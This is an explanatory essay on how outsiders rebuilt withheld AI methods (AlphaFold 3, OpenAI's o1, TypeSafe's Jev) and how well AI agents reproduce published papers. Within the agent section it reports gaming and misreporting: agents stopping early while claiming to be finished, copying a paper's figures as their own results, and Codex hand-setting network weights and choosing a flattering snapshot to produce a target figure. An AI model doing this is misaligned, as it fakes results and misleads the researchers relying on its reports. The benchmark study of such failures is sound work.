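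Other details were ambiguous or missing. DeepMind called the four MSA blocks "homogeneous", and Ligo couldn't tell whether this meant they shared weights or just had the same design. The paper also describes one operation as more efficient than its predecessor in AlphaFold 2, but a simple PyTorch version used four times as much memory as an optimised kernel for the older operation. A volunteer had to write a special kernel to fix this.

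These mistakes slowed the rebuilders somewhat but didn't stop anyone. An experienced reader could recognise each one by comparing the pseudocode with AlphaFold 2 or the wider diffusion literature, and could test a correction in a small training run. Ligo also published its list, so later teams could start from it.

### Public data, old code and a modest bill

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a free archive of structures that laboratories have measured over half a century, often at great expense. Journals generally require biologists to deposit a structure there before publishing it. Abramson and colleagues trained their model on structures released up to 30 September 2021, and Wohlwend and colleagues could use the same archive and cut-off date. The groups that rebuilt DALL-E had no comparable free dataset until LAION's volunteers made one.

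The PDB still needed a lot of preparation. Wohlwend told Ouyang that biologists built it for other biologists, and that learning its many odd cases took "a lot of trial and error". For instance, some entries contain overlapping small molecules, and the Boltz-1 team suspects that training on these caused its model to stack molecules on top of each other.

The teams rebuilding AlphaFold 3 also had AlphaFold 2's code and OpenFold, the Columbia group's trainable version of it. Ligo took several components from OpenFold, as did Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance for *Protenix*. Boltz-1 trained partly on about 270,000 predicted structures that the OpenFold project had published. Baidu had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 itself, as *HelixFold* (2022) describes. Because DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, withholding AlphaFold 3's code in 2024 was much less effective at keeping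 others from rebuilding it.

Training was expensive for a university but cheap by the standards of large language models. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 for about 20 days on 256 A100 chips:

256 × 20 × 24 ≈ 123,000 chip-hours

That is about a tenth of what Meta used for OPT, and would cost roughly $370,000 at $3 an hour. Boltz-1 needed about a quarter as much computing time, or roughly $90,000. Most of the saving came from training on fewer examples. DeepMind's run had nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples each, and MIT's had 68,000 steps of 128, so DeepMind's used about 4.4 times as many examples in total.

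MIT's team also trained on smaller pieces of each structure, up to 512 tokens instead of 768. A token here is an amino acid, a DNA or RNA base, or a single atom of another molecule. Much of the network's computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, and a 512-token piece needs about 30% as much of that computation as a 768-token piece. The team thinks the smaller pieces may be another reason its model sometimes stacked chains.

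Phil Wang, who had coded open versions of DALL-E and Imagen, also wrote one of AlphaFold 3. As with the image generators, there was no usable model until groups that could pay for training produced one, but this time there were more such groups and they needed less money.

### Whom the six months delayed

Withholding the code and weights held up some research. A laboratory that wanted 10,000 predictions would have needed nearly three years at ten a day, and it couldn't have submitted new drug molecules. Researchers who wanted to modify the model or find out where it fails had no code or weights to work with. Several teams also spent months and a lot of computing rebuilding a model that already existed.

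Many researchers waited less than 187 days, because HelixFold3 and Chai-1 came out first. DeepMind's November release changed little for drug companies, which weren't allowed to use it. They got a comparable model from Chai Discovery 124 days after the paper and a fully open one from MIT in November. Several of the rebuilds came with training code and permission for commercial use, so they may have left researchers better off in the end than an ordinary release from DeepMind would have.

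The case that the delay prevented misuse is much weaker. AlphaFold 3 only predicts structures, so someone who wanted to use it to alter a toxin or a virus would still need other tools, a laboratory and considerable skill. AlphaFold 2 was already public, as was RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a less accurate model that handles many of the same molecules. Withholding AlphaFold 3 denied an attacker only its improvement over these models, and only until somebody rebuilt it. There is no well-known case of anyone using AlphaFold 3 or a rebuild to cause harm, although that is little evidence of whether a longer delay would have been useful for a more dangerous model.

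DeepMind's check on who receives the AlphaFold 3 weights was an even weaker safeguard, because by the time it began, anyone could download Chai-1 without an academic affiliation.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the MIT group and the drug company Recursion went beyond AlphaFold 3 with Boltz-2, which also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Drug developers care about this at least as much as about the shape. The two teams report that Boltz-2 approaches the accuracy of detailed physical simulations with a thousandth of the computation. They released it under the MIT licence too.

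ByteDance released Protenix-v1 with code and weights in February 2026, and designed it to match AlphaFold 3 using comparable training data, model size and computing per prediction. The Daily Pac's *ByteDance Releases Protenix-v1* (2026) describes an accompanying set of more than 6,000 test structures. According to *Using Protenix-v2*, a later version has 464 million weights, less than a third as many as GPT-2, and is better at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, one of AlphaFold 3's weak points.

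Isomorphic Labs has become more secretive. In February 2026 it announced its Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE) and reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with unfamiliar proteins and small molecules. It published benchmark results but no code, weights or pseudocode. Another group, Aureka Research, has a public project called OpenDDE, which *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) cites alongside Boltz-2 and Protenix-v1. Anyone trying to match IsoDDE has the same public archive as in 2024 and much better open models to start from, but no description of the method.

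## OpenAI o1 and Jev, rebuilt without a paper

When OpenAI announced its language model o1 in September 2024, it published results but no method, as Isomorphic Labs did with IsoDDE. About four months later, anyone could download a model that scored about as well and read how its developers had trained it. In September 2026 a start-up called TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, without a paper or weights, and programmers posted imitations within days. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for secrecy, and TypeSafe sells access to Jev, so neither is a clear example of publication restraint. Both cases still show how far outsiders can get without a published description of the method.

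### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company explained in general terms that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use this reasoning well, for instance by noticing a mistake and trying another approach. Charts in the announcement showed o1's scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, though each further gain took several times as much computing. The model solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

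OpenAI did not release the weights, the training problems or the rules for rewarding answers. It showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, though the announcement included a few complete examples. It hid the raw reasoning partly for competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor reasoning it had not trained to look presentable.

Outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. Many suspected a tree search, in which the program explores several continuations as a chess program explores moves. Others suspected a second network that graded each step of the reasoning, because OpenAI had published work on that idea in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both and gave up on them. It found that text has too many possible continuations to search well, and that a "step" is hard to define, let alone grade reliably.

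These wrong turns made extra work for followers but didn't delay them much. On 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek put a reasoning model on its website that solved 52.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, the version of o1 then on sale. About a week later, Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, which solved 50%. DeepSeek released the weights of its finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a paper on its own reasoning model the same day R1 was released.

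By this measure, withholding the description bought OpenAI less time than it had gained with GPT-2, whose method it had published.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without showing it any worked examples. The training program gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the expected place. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to recheck its work without being trained on examples of doing so. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

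R1 fixed this with four stages:

1. DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had this model write many solutions and kept the good ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and trained the base model again on the whole set.
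4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. PPO, the older algorithm, usually needs a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

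Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's advantage. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

- Correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73
- Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The program then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on each update like PPO's clipping. A correct answer has a smaller advantage when more of the answers are correct, so if three of the four were correct, each would have an advantage of only 0.58. If all four were correct, or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing about correctness from that problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

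The formula leaves a small choice to the reader, which is whether to divide by n or n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. PyTorch's function divides by n − 1 by default, which would give 1.5 and −0.5 in the first example. With the groups of 16 that DeepSeek used, the difference is only about 3%.

When Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, including the R1-Zero run. That is about a twentieth of what it spent on V3's final training run.

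### TinyZero, s1 and Open-R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method, but it didn't release the training data or code. Other groups began recreating the missing pieces within days, and some spent very little.

In TinyZero, researchers at Berkeley tried R1-Zero's method on small Qwen models for less than $30. They used a number game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 4, 6 and 25, for example, (25 − 4) × 6 makes 126. A model with half a billion weights only learned to guess and stop, but models with 1.5 billion or more learned to try a combination, check it and try another. This showed that DeepSeek's account of the method was broadly correct. TinyZero didn't produce a general reasoning model, since its training covered only a couple of arithmetic tasks.

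To build s1, a group led from Stanford collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, then trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. To make the model reason for longer, the program removed the marker that ended its reasoning and added the word "Wait". The model solved 57% of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview but well short of the full o1. The $14 doesn't include earlier experiments or the much larger pool of questions from which the group chose its 1,000.

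Open-R1, a Hugging Face project, set out to publish the missing data and code. It used R1 to write 800,000 solutions to 400,000 mathematics problems. At its reported rate of about 25 solutions per H100 per hour, this would have taken 32,000 H100-hours and cost $64,000. After filtering, it published solutions to 220,000 of the problems. A small model trained on them performed nearly as well as a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

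Only TinyZero tested whether outsiders could reimplement the method at low cost. The other two relied on distillation, which works better for small models. DeepSeek compared the approaches on a Qwen base with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning applied directly to that base gave an AIME score of 47.0%, while training it on 800,000 examples from R1 gave 72.6%. Raw reasoning is therefore valuable to competitors, which gave OpenAI good commercial reasons to hide it. Google, whose Gemini had supplied the reasoning for s1, replaced raw reasoning with summaries in May 2025. But DeepSeek leaves R1's reasoning fully visible, and its licence lets people train other models on that reasoning.

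### The accusations of distillation

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. It didn't publish the evidence. During the review of the Nature paper, DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

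In February 2026, OpenAI repeated its accusation to US lawmakers, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Some outside researchers thought the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were too few to explain much of DeepSeek's progress. Others pointed out that American companies had trained on other people's writing without asking.

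Outsiders can't settle how much DeepSeek copied. It could hardly have copied o1's reasoning wholesale, because OpenAI hid it. It could have used final answers, or the outputs of other OpenAI models, to improve V3 or to prepare some of R1's training examples. Other groups have since applied R1's reinforcement learning to many models, so it doesn't depend on such copying. If the accusations are true, R1 is weaker evidence that DeepSeek could have built the whole system alone, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI protected its method by hiding it.

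### Jev

TypeSafe announced Jev on 14 September 2026. A programmer sends it a document, such as a customer's email, and a list of questions, and Jev returns numbers. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes three kinds of question: yes or no, a choice from a list, and a rating on a scale. A shop might use Jev to send each complaint to the right department, and have a person check any complaint where the most likely department has a probability below 90%.

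This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. An ordinary language model can write that it is 90% sure, but it generates that statement like any other text, and the number may not match how often the model is right.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida (2026), gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. He writes that Jev answers every question in parallel and can't produce free text. He names the training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but TypeSafe didn't publish the recipe, the data or the size of the model.

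### What 10,000 calls revealed

Three days later, Hume (2026) proposed a design for Jev in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, after sending about 10,000 requests to its API. Hume also read TypeSafe's documentation and searched earlier research with the help of an OpenAI model.

Users of an API can't see the program behind it, but they can measure how long it takes. Suppose a customer asks 50 questions of 40 tokens each about a report of 10,000 tokens. A service that rereads the report for every question processes 50 × 10,040 = 502,000 tokens, while one that reads it once and reuses the result processes 10,000 + 50 × 40 = 12,000. As the customer adds questions, the first should slow down sharply and the second hardly at all. Hume looked for patterns like this by varying the length of the input, and also reordered the questions, which would probably change some of the answers if the questions could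 influence each other.

Hume concluded that Jev is probably a transformer that reads the document once, handles each question in a separate branch and turns its internal numbers directly into probabilities. Hume considered the single reading and the direct probabilities well supported. TypeSafe had already announced that Jev works in parallel and generates no text, so the experiments partly confirmed what readers would have expected from the announcement.

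The least certain part was the inference that TypeSafe used a "sparse" network, which uses only some of its weights for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Hume argued largely that such a network would suit the job so well that it would be odd if TypeSafe hadn't used one. That is a reasonable guess about what competent engineers would do. Timing also can't show much about how TypeSafe trained the model.

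### Kev

Jared Palmer, an engineering executive at the AI company Cognition, used Hume's description to build an open version called Kev. *Kev-9B* (Hermes, 2026) dates the first version to about 17 September, the day Hume's essay appeared. Hermes is a blog written by a language model, so its details may be unreliable.

Palmer built Kev by adding two small parts to one of Alibaba's open Qwen base models rather than training a language model, according to *kev* (2026) from PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for PyTorch users.

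The first part is a LoRA adapter. It leaves each of the base model's large matrices W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With Kev's setting, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Only A and B need training, which saves a lot of memory.

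The second part is a readout that scores each permitted answer against a "decision" token and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax. Kev puts the document and all the questions in one sequence, and a mask like the one in the ten-line attention layer lets each question attend to the document but not to the other questions. Kev doesn't need Jev's sparse network, because the rest of Hume's design also works with an ordinary one. Palmer also copied TypeSafe's public request format, so a program written for Jev can use Kev if you change the address it sends requests to.

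PyTorchKR reports that, according to their model cards, two early versions with 4 billion and 8 billion weights were not trained on Jev's outputs. If so, they are reimplementations from a description an outsider had inferred, not distilled copies. Palmer then moved to newer Qwen models in an overnight series of experiments that AI agents helped run. Hermes puts the cost at about $475 out of a $500 budget.

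Kev's scores need some care, because Palmer retrained the models on 21 September and tested them on two sets of questions. The figures that technews (2026), in *Qwen3.5の上に乗せた「小さな意思決定モデル」Kevが公開された*, reports from Kev's repository are the later ones. All of the accuracies below are for questions from sources that Kev did not train on:

| Model | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
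| Jev | 85.7% | Not run |
| Kev, 8 billion weights (early version) | 77.4% | — |
| Kev, 4 billion weights (retrained) | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Kev, 9 billion weights (retrained) | 82.2% | 85.2% |

The fair comparison is between 82.2% and 85.7%, because Palmer ran Jev only on the development questions. Hermes compares an older Kev test score with Jev's development score, which makes the models look closer than they were. Even the fair comparison isn't fully controlled, because nobody outside TypeSafe knows whether Jev trained on some of these public questions.

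Kev trailed Jev by more on its probabilities than on its answers. The Brier score averages the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. On the development questions, technews reports 0.286 for the largest Kev, and Hermes reports 0.211 for Jev. Hermes also reports that Kev did worst on questions that needed general knowledge and on date arithmetic. Kev's small base model probably explains the missing knowledge, and TypeSafe's undisclosed training may explain the gap in probabilities.

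### How close the imitations came

A very crude imitation of Jev needs no training. O.Carmo, in *Jev in 25 lines of Python*, asks a small Qwen model whether an email is legitimate, spam or phishing and labels the choices A, B and C. The program reads the scores the model gives to those three letters as the next token, which are 26.254, 27.262 and 29.614, and applies softmax to them alone, without having the model write an answer. The resulting probabilities are 3.1%, 8.4% and 88.5%, so the email is probably phishing.

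This trick works much better with a better base model. In NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser*, an unmodified Qwen model with 4 billion weights agreed with the expected answers on 84.5% of 102 of TypeSafe's public examples, against a published 88.3% for Jev. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights agreed on only 40.7%. PyTorchKR's *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) summarises a paper in which a similar method, also without training, got 188 of 231 questions right, or 81.4%. Training an adapter raised this to 84.0%, but the researchers did not report this difference as statistically significant.

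By the time of the fullest comparison, there were dozens of imitations. A Hugging Face engineer known as apolinário runs the Decision Index, which scores 70 models on the same 38 benchmarks. PyTorchKR's *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026) gives the leading results on 5 October, three weeks after Jev's launch:

| Model | Score | How its developers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 57.91 | TypeSafe's undisclosed method |
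| Surogate Rune 26B-A4B v3 | 57.44 | Open model |
| Decider chat | 57.33 | A way of reading answers from Google's open Gemma 4, with no further training |

Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, an adapter for an open Qwen model, scored 56.88 on the same version of the index. Jev scored less than half a point higher, so a different choice of benchmarks could reverse the order.

Another test, JevBench, combines intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. In Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), dated 20 September, Jev led an open system based on Qwen by 75.4 to 74.7. Its lead was larger on calibration (83 to 73) than on intelligence (90 to 86). By 5 October, Jev had fallen to third place overall. The same engineer's tracker listed 66 projects related to Jev, of which 33 had trained something new. None of them had reproduced TypeSafe's training method exactly. The reading trick reproduces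 Jev's speed and type of answer but not its calibration.

Large companies followed too. Cornelißen (2026), in *Decision-Modelle*, lists an OpenAI service for such decisions by 7 October, and Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reports Microsoft's version six days later. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, published a separate index whose top three decision models came from other companies. Claude Haiku 5.5, an ordinary language model, scored higher than all three but took about 33 seconds per task, compared with 92 milliseconds for Jev.

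### What followers learn from an announcement

Often the most useful information in an announcement is that a method works. Before o1, a company considering a large investment in reinforcement learning for reasoning risked getting nothing for its money. OpenAI's charts removed much of that risk, and its examples of raw reasoning showed what a successful model's output looked like. OpenAI's GPT-3 papers had similarly reassured rivals about very large language models.

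Rivals can also get clues from a product about how it works. TypeSafe's prices and response times made it unlikely that Jev was writing out its answers one token at a time. Its documentation specified every kind of question and answer, because customers needed that to use the service. Once a product is on sale, rivals can also use its API to compare their own model's answers with the original's on any question, instead of relying on a few published scores. Palmer could run Jev on the questions he used for Kev for about two cents a set.

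Any measure of how much time secrecy gained OpenAI should include the period before it announced o1. In November 2023, journalists reported that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If the two were the same project, DeepSeek's R1 arrived about 14 months after OpenAI had early results, but only four months after it announced o1. Hiding the result may therefore have gained OpenAI more time than hiding the method, though it couldn't sell a product based on the result while keeping it secret.

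Both rebuilds drew on existing work, so neither shows that outsiders could rebuild any secret method this quickly. DeepSeek had its algorithm before o1 appeared and was already working on mathematical reasoning. Jev's basic idea was older still. Since 2018, programmers had been adding heads to BERT that assign probabilities to a list of labels. Two projects are in apolinário's tracker because their developers claim to have done the same thing first. A method that didn't closely resemble public work would probably take longer to rebuild, though it is hard to name one in recent deep learning.

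### Starting from someone else's base model

Palmer could build Kev for a few hundred dollars because Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen. Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter base model behind an early Kev on 36 trillion tokens. By the usual formula for training compute, at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $2.4 million, nearly 5,000 times Palmer's overnight budget. TinyZero and s1 also used Qwen models. DeepSeek, however, had trained V3 itself and was already a capable actor.

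People who reimplement a model benefit again whenever somebody releases a better base model. Hermes reports that Kev gained 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.7) when Palmer replaced Qwen3 with Qwen3.5 and changed nothing else, so Palmer didn't need to learn anything new about Jev to get the improvement.

The choice of base model can make it hard to tell what a new method contributed. In 2025, a team led by University of Washington researchers trained a Qwen mathematics model using reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. The training seems to have brought out habits that Qwen already had, so a cheap success on Qwen may be weak evidence of how the same method would work on another base model.

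Groups like these depend on the companies that release base models. If Alibaba and the others stopped releasing them, the existing weights would still be available, but such a group would have to build on an ageing model or find the money to train a new one.

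## AI agents that rebuild methods from papers

AI agents helped Jared Palmer run the overnight experiments behind Kev. Other researchers have tested whether agents can reimplement a published method without human help. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads files, writes and runs code, reads the error messages and tries again until it stops or its time runs out. The best success rates in tests from 2026 range from 15% to 100%, largely because researchers defined success differently.

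### PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, asked agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the authors' code. Each agent received the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and had up to 12 hours on a machine with one modest GPU. It could search the internet, except for a list of forbidden sites, and had to submit its code with a single script that reran every experiment. The researchers ran this script on a fresh machine, which made it harder for an agent to pass off copied numbers as results.

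One of each paper's authors helped write its marking scheme, which took several weeks per paper. The scheme divides the paper into smaller and smaller requirements, with 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. Some concern whether the code for a step looks correct, some whether the step ran, and some whether the result matches the paper. A language model marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is a weighted average of these marks.

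Suppose that for one paper, writing the code counts for 50% of the score, running it for 20% and matching the results for 30%. An agent that writes and runs everything correctly but reproduces none of the published results would score 70%.

The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored below 10%. Most models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, o1 rose to 24.4% but Claude fell to 16.1%, so the ranking depended partly on the set-up. The agents' final scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which suggests that few contained a substantial training run.

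Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people tried to reimplement each of four papers, and the researchers kept the best attempt at each. On three of the papers, those attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

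The experts who scored 41.4% had AI assistance from ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and they worked on papers they felt confident about. Raff's 63.5% isn't directly comparable, because it is the share of papers he reproduced, with no partial credit, and he sometimes spent months on a single paper.

### What the 93% measures

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, and its model card lists a PaperBench score of 93.0%. According to a note below the results, this score is for the Code-Dev version of the test, in which the judge reads the agent's code and nobody reruns the experiments. The agent in the example above would score 100% on Code-Dev despite matching none of the paper's results.

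| Model | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|
| o1 (2025) | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |

The o1 score comes from Starace and colleagues and the rest from Qwen's card. The two sources used different judges and instructions, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, a change of judge can't easily explain a rise from 43% to 93% in about 16 months.

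It's harder to say what 93% on Code-Dev would be on the full test. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions, and fitted this line:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

The line gives 24.5% for o1, almost exactly its real score, and 47% for Qwen3.8-Max. The Qwen figure is probably too low, because the line describes a model that made little progress after the first hour, and newer models are much better at long tasks. Qwen's model card doesn't include a score for the full test.

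OpenAI used to report results on a version of PaperBench that included running the experiments. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex beat the company's earlier models on ten of the benchmark's papers. OpenAI's March 2026 safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking no longer listed PaperBench among its tests for AI self-improvement.

The age of the papers also makes recent scores harder to interpret. Almost all of the authors' code has been online since about 2024, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned it during training. That would give such models an advantage on a test that marks only code.

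### RECLAIM

The papers in RECLAIM are more recent, and each has a single target. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim, and set the target result. For example, the target for a paper on adapting image-recognition models is 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. The agent had to come within a set tolerance of the target in an experiment it ran itself. It could use whatever the authors had released and a compute budget of up to 96 H100-hours.

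| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 4 (12%) | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

Four agents each tried every paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, audited the attempts by tracing each reported number back to the run that produced it. Three people graded the same attempts without seeing the model's grades, and their grades matched the model's fairly well.

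The table's rows cover different papers, so missing code may not explain the drop in success rate from 41% to 15%. Papers released without code may also be vaguer or use methods that are harder to rebuild. For DeepSeek's model, chance could easily produce the gap between the first two rows, but not the gap between the first and last. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same papers with and without code. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, AutoExperiment, that does something similar on a small scale by removing up to five functions from the working code of four papers.

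Agents failed on most papers in RECLAIM even when they had all the materials. Yet recent models get nearly full marks on CORE-Bench, an older test of rerunning released code. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work, while RECLAIM uses code as it was released, whether or not it works. For seven papers, a setting in the released model's files differed from the one in the paper.

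The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of those attempts, 38 were on papers without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually tested the new component against a published number before using much computing time on it. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. No person repeated those experiments, so the misses could be due to the agent, an unlucky random seed or the paper itself.

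### Why the scores differ so much

The biggest difference between the 93% and 15% results is partial credit. PaperBench gives most of the marks to a method that is mostly right, but RECLAIM's headline figure counts it as a failure. Salunkhe and colleagues also graded every attempt from 0 to 10, and DeepSeek's model averaged 5.13 while fully reproducing only 27 of the 100 papers. Of the 33 papers with code but no weights, it scored at least 6 on 22 and reached the target on nine.

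Stopping early is also a bigger problem in RECLAIM, because an agent that stops after writing plausible code has no numerical result to report, while on Code-Dev it can still do very well. Failed attempts in RECLAIM used an average of 29% of their chip time. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, the agents used about 6% of their chip time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Agents also stop early outside machine learning. In MirrorCode, where agents rebuild whole programs by observing how the originals behave, 97.4% of attempts ended before the agent had used half of its token budget.

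The agents in PaperBench also had clarifications from the authors. Those in RECLAIM had only what came with the paper, which is all outsiders would have if a developer were deliberately withholding a method.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. One of the models they tested, Qwen3.6-27B, has about 1% as many weights as Qwen3.8-Max. The 15% is therefore better read as a lower bound on what agents could do in September 2026. The strongest models would probably do a good deal better, though we can't tell how much better from their Code-Dev scores.

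### Making agents finish the job

If agents fail largely because they stop early and don't check their work, better supervision should help. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, tried a strict checklist. Their agent first lists the computational claims in the paper it is replicating. For each claim, it must save the code and settings it used, a record of the run and a comparison with the paper, and it must cover the claim in its final report. Separate programs check that all of this exists for every claim before the agent can declare the job complete. They also look for figures copied from the paper, which an agent might otherwise present as its own results.

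Hans and Bilionis ran the agent 12 times on four papers about machine learning for physical systems, without the papers' original code. Every run finished, and the agent matched all 158 targets it had recorded.

That perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds because the agent chose the targets and the rules for accepting a match. When it worked on the same paper again, it divided the claims differently and applied different rules. The papers appeared between 2016 and 2023, and some of their methods are widely known, so the underlying model's training data probably included similar code. Bilionis had also co-written one of the papers. The experiment is good evidence that a checklist can help an agent finish working through a fairly small computational paper, but it doesn't show how often the agent would reach numbers somebody else fixed in advance, as in RECLAIM.

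Another approach is to train a second model to supervise the first. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues introduced Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that directs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. To train it, they built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and gave the agent an hour and one seventh of an H200 GPU to reproduce it, using a smaller experiment if necessary.

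Falck and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in RECLAIM, on 242 of the tasks with a version of GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek's R1. A correct replication has no single checkable answer, so another copy of Codex assigned the reward. It read the agent's code, could rerun it, and graded criteria such as whether the experiment tested the paper's claim.

In one task, a network had to learn precise timing, and its training failed at first. Codex then set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing whether the network could learn. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network. When Codex worked alone, it steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a saved snapshot that showed it.

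The other 68 tasks came from scientific fields that Faraday hadn't trained on. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of them, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before this training, the same Qwen model did worst, although it could also use Codex. Automatically rewriting Codex's instructions 24 times hardly helped. Deciding which experiment to run therefore seems to be a partly separate skill from coding, and a fairly small model can learn it.

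These scores depend on the judge, which is far from perfect. On a set of difficult cases, its rankings correlated at 0.19 with those of human experts, though the experts agreed with each other at only 0.30. People preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 comparisons, but Falck and colleagues had chosen cases where the judge had already rated Faraday clearly better.

All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contains less about recent work and because recent experiments are harder to scale down. If so, tests on famous old papers will overstate how well an agent can rebuild a newly published method, which is the case that matters most to a developer considering whether to withhold code.

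### A public trial on 2,226 papers

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a guide for coding agents in a public attempt to reproduce the main claims of the conference's papers. Hugging Face gave free GPU credits to 750 participants. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

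That is more papers than Raff managed, though he worked alone and without the authors' code. Different teams reached conflicting conclusions on 242 papers, and some tests were much smaller than the original experiments. Participants could choose their papers, so 12% isn't an estimate of the share of ICML papers an agent can reproduce.

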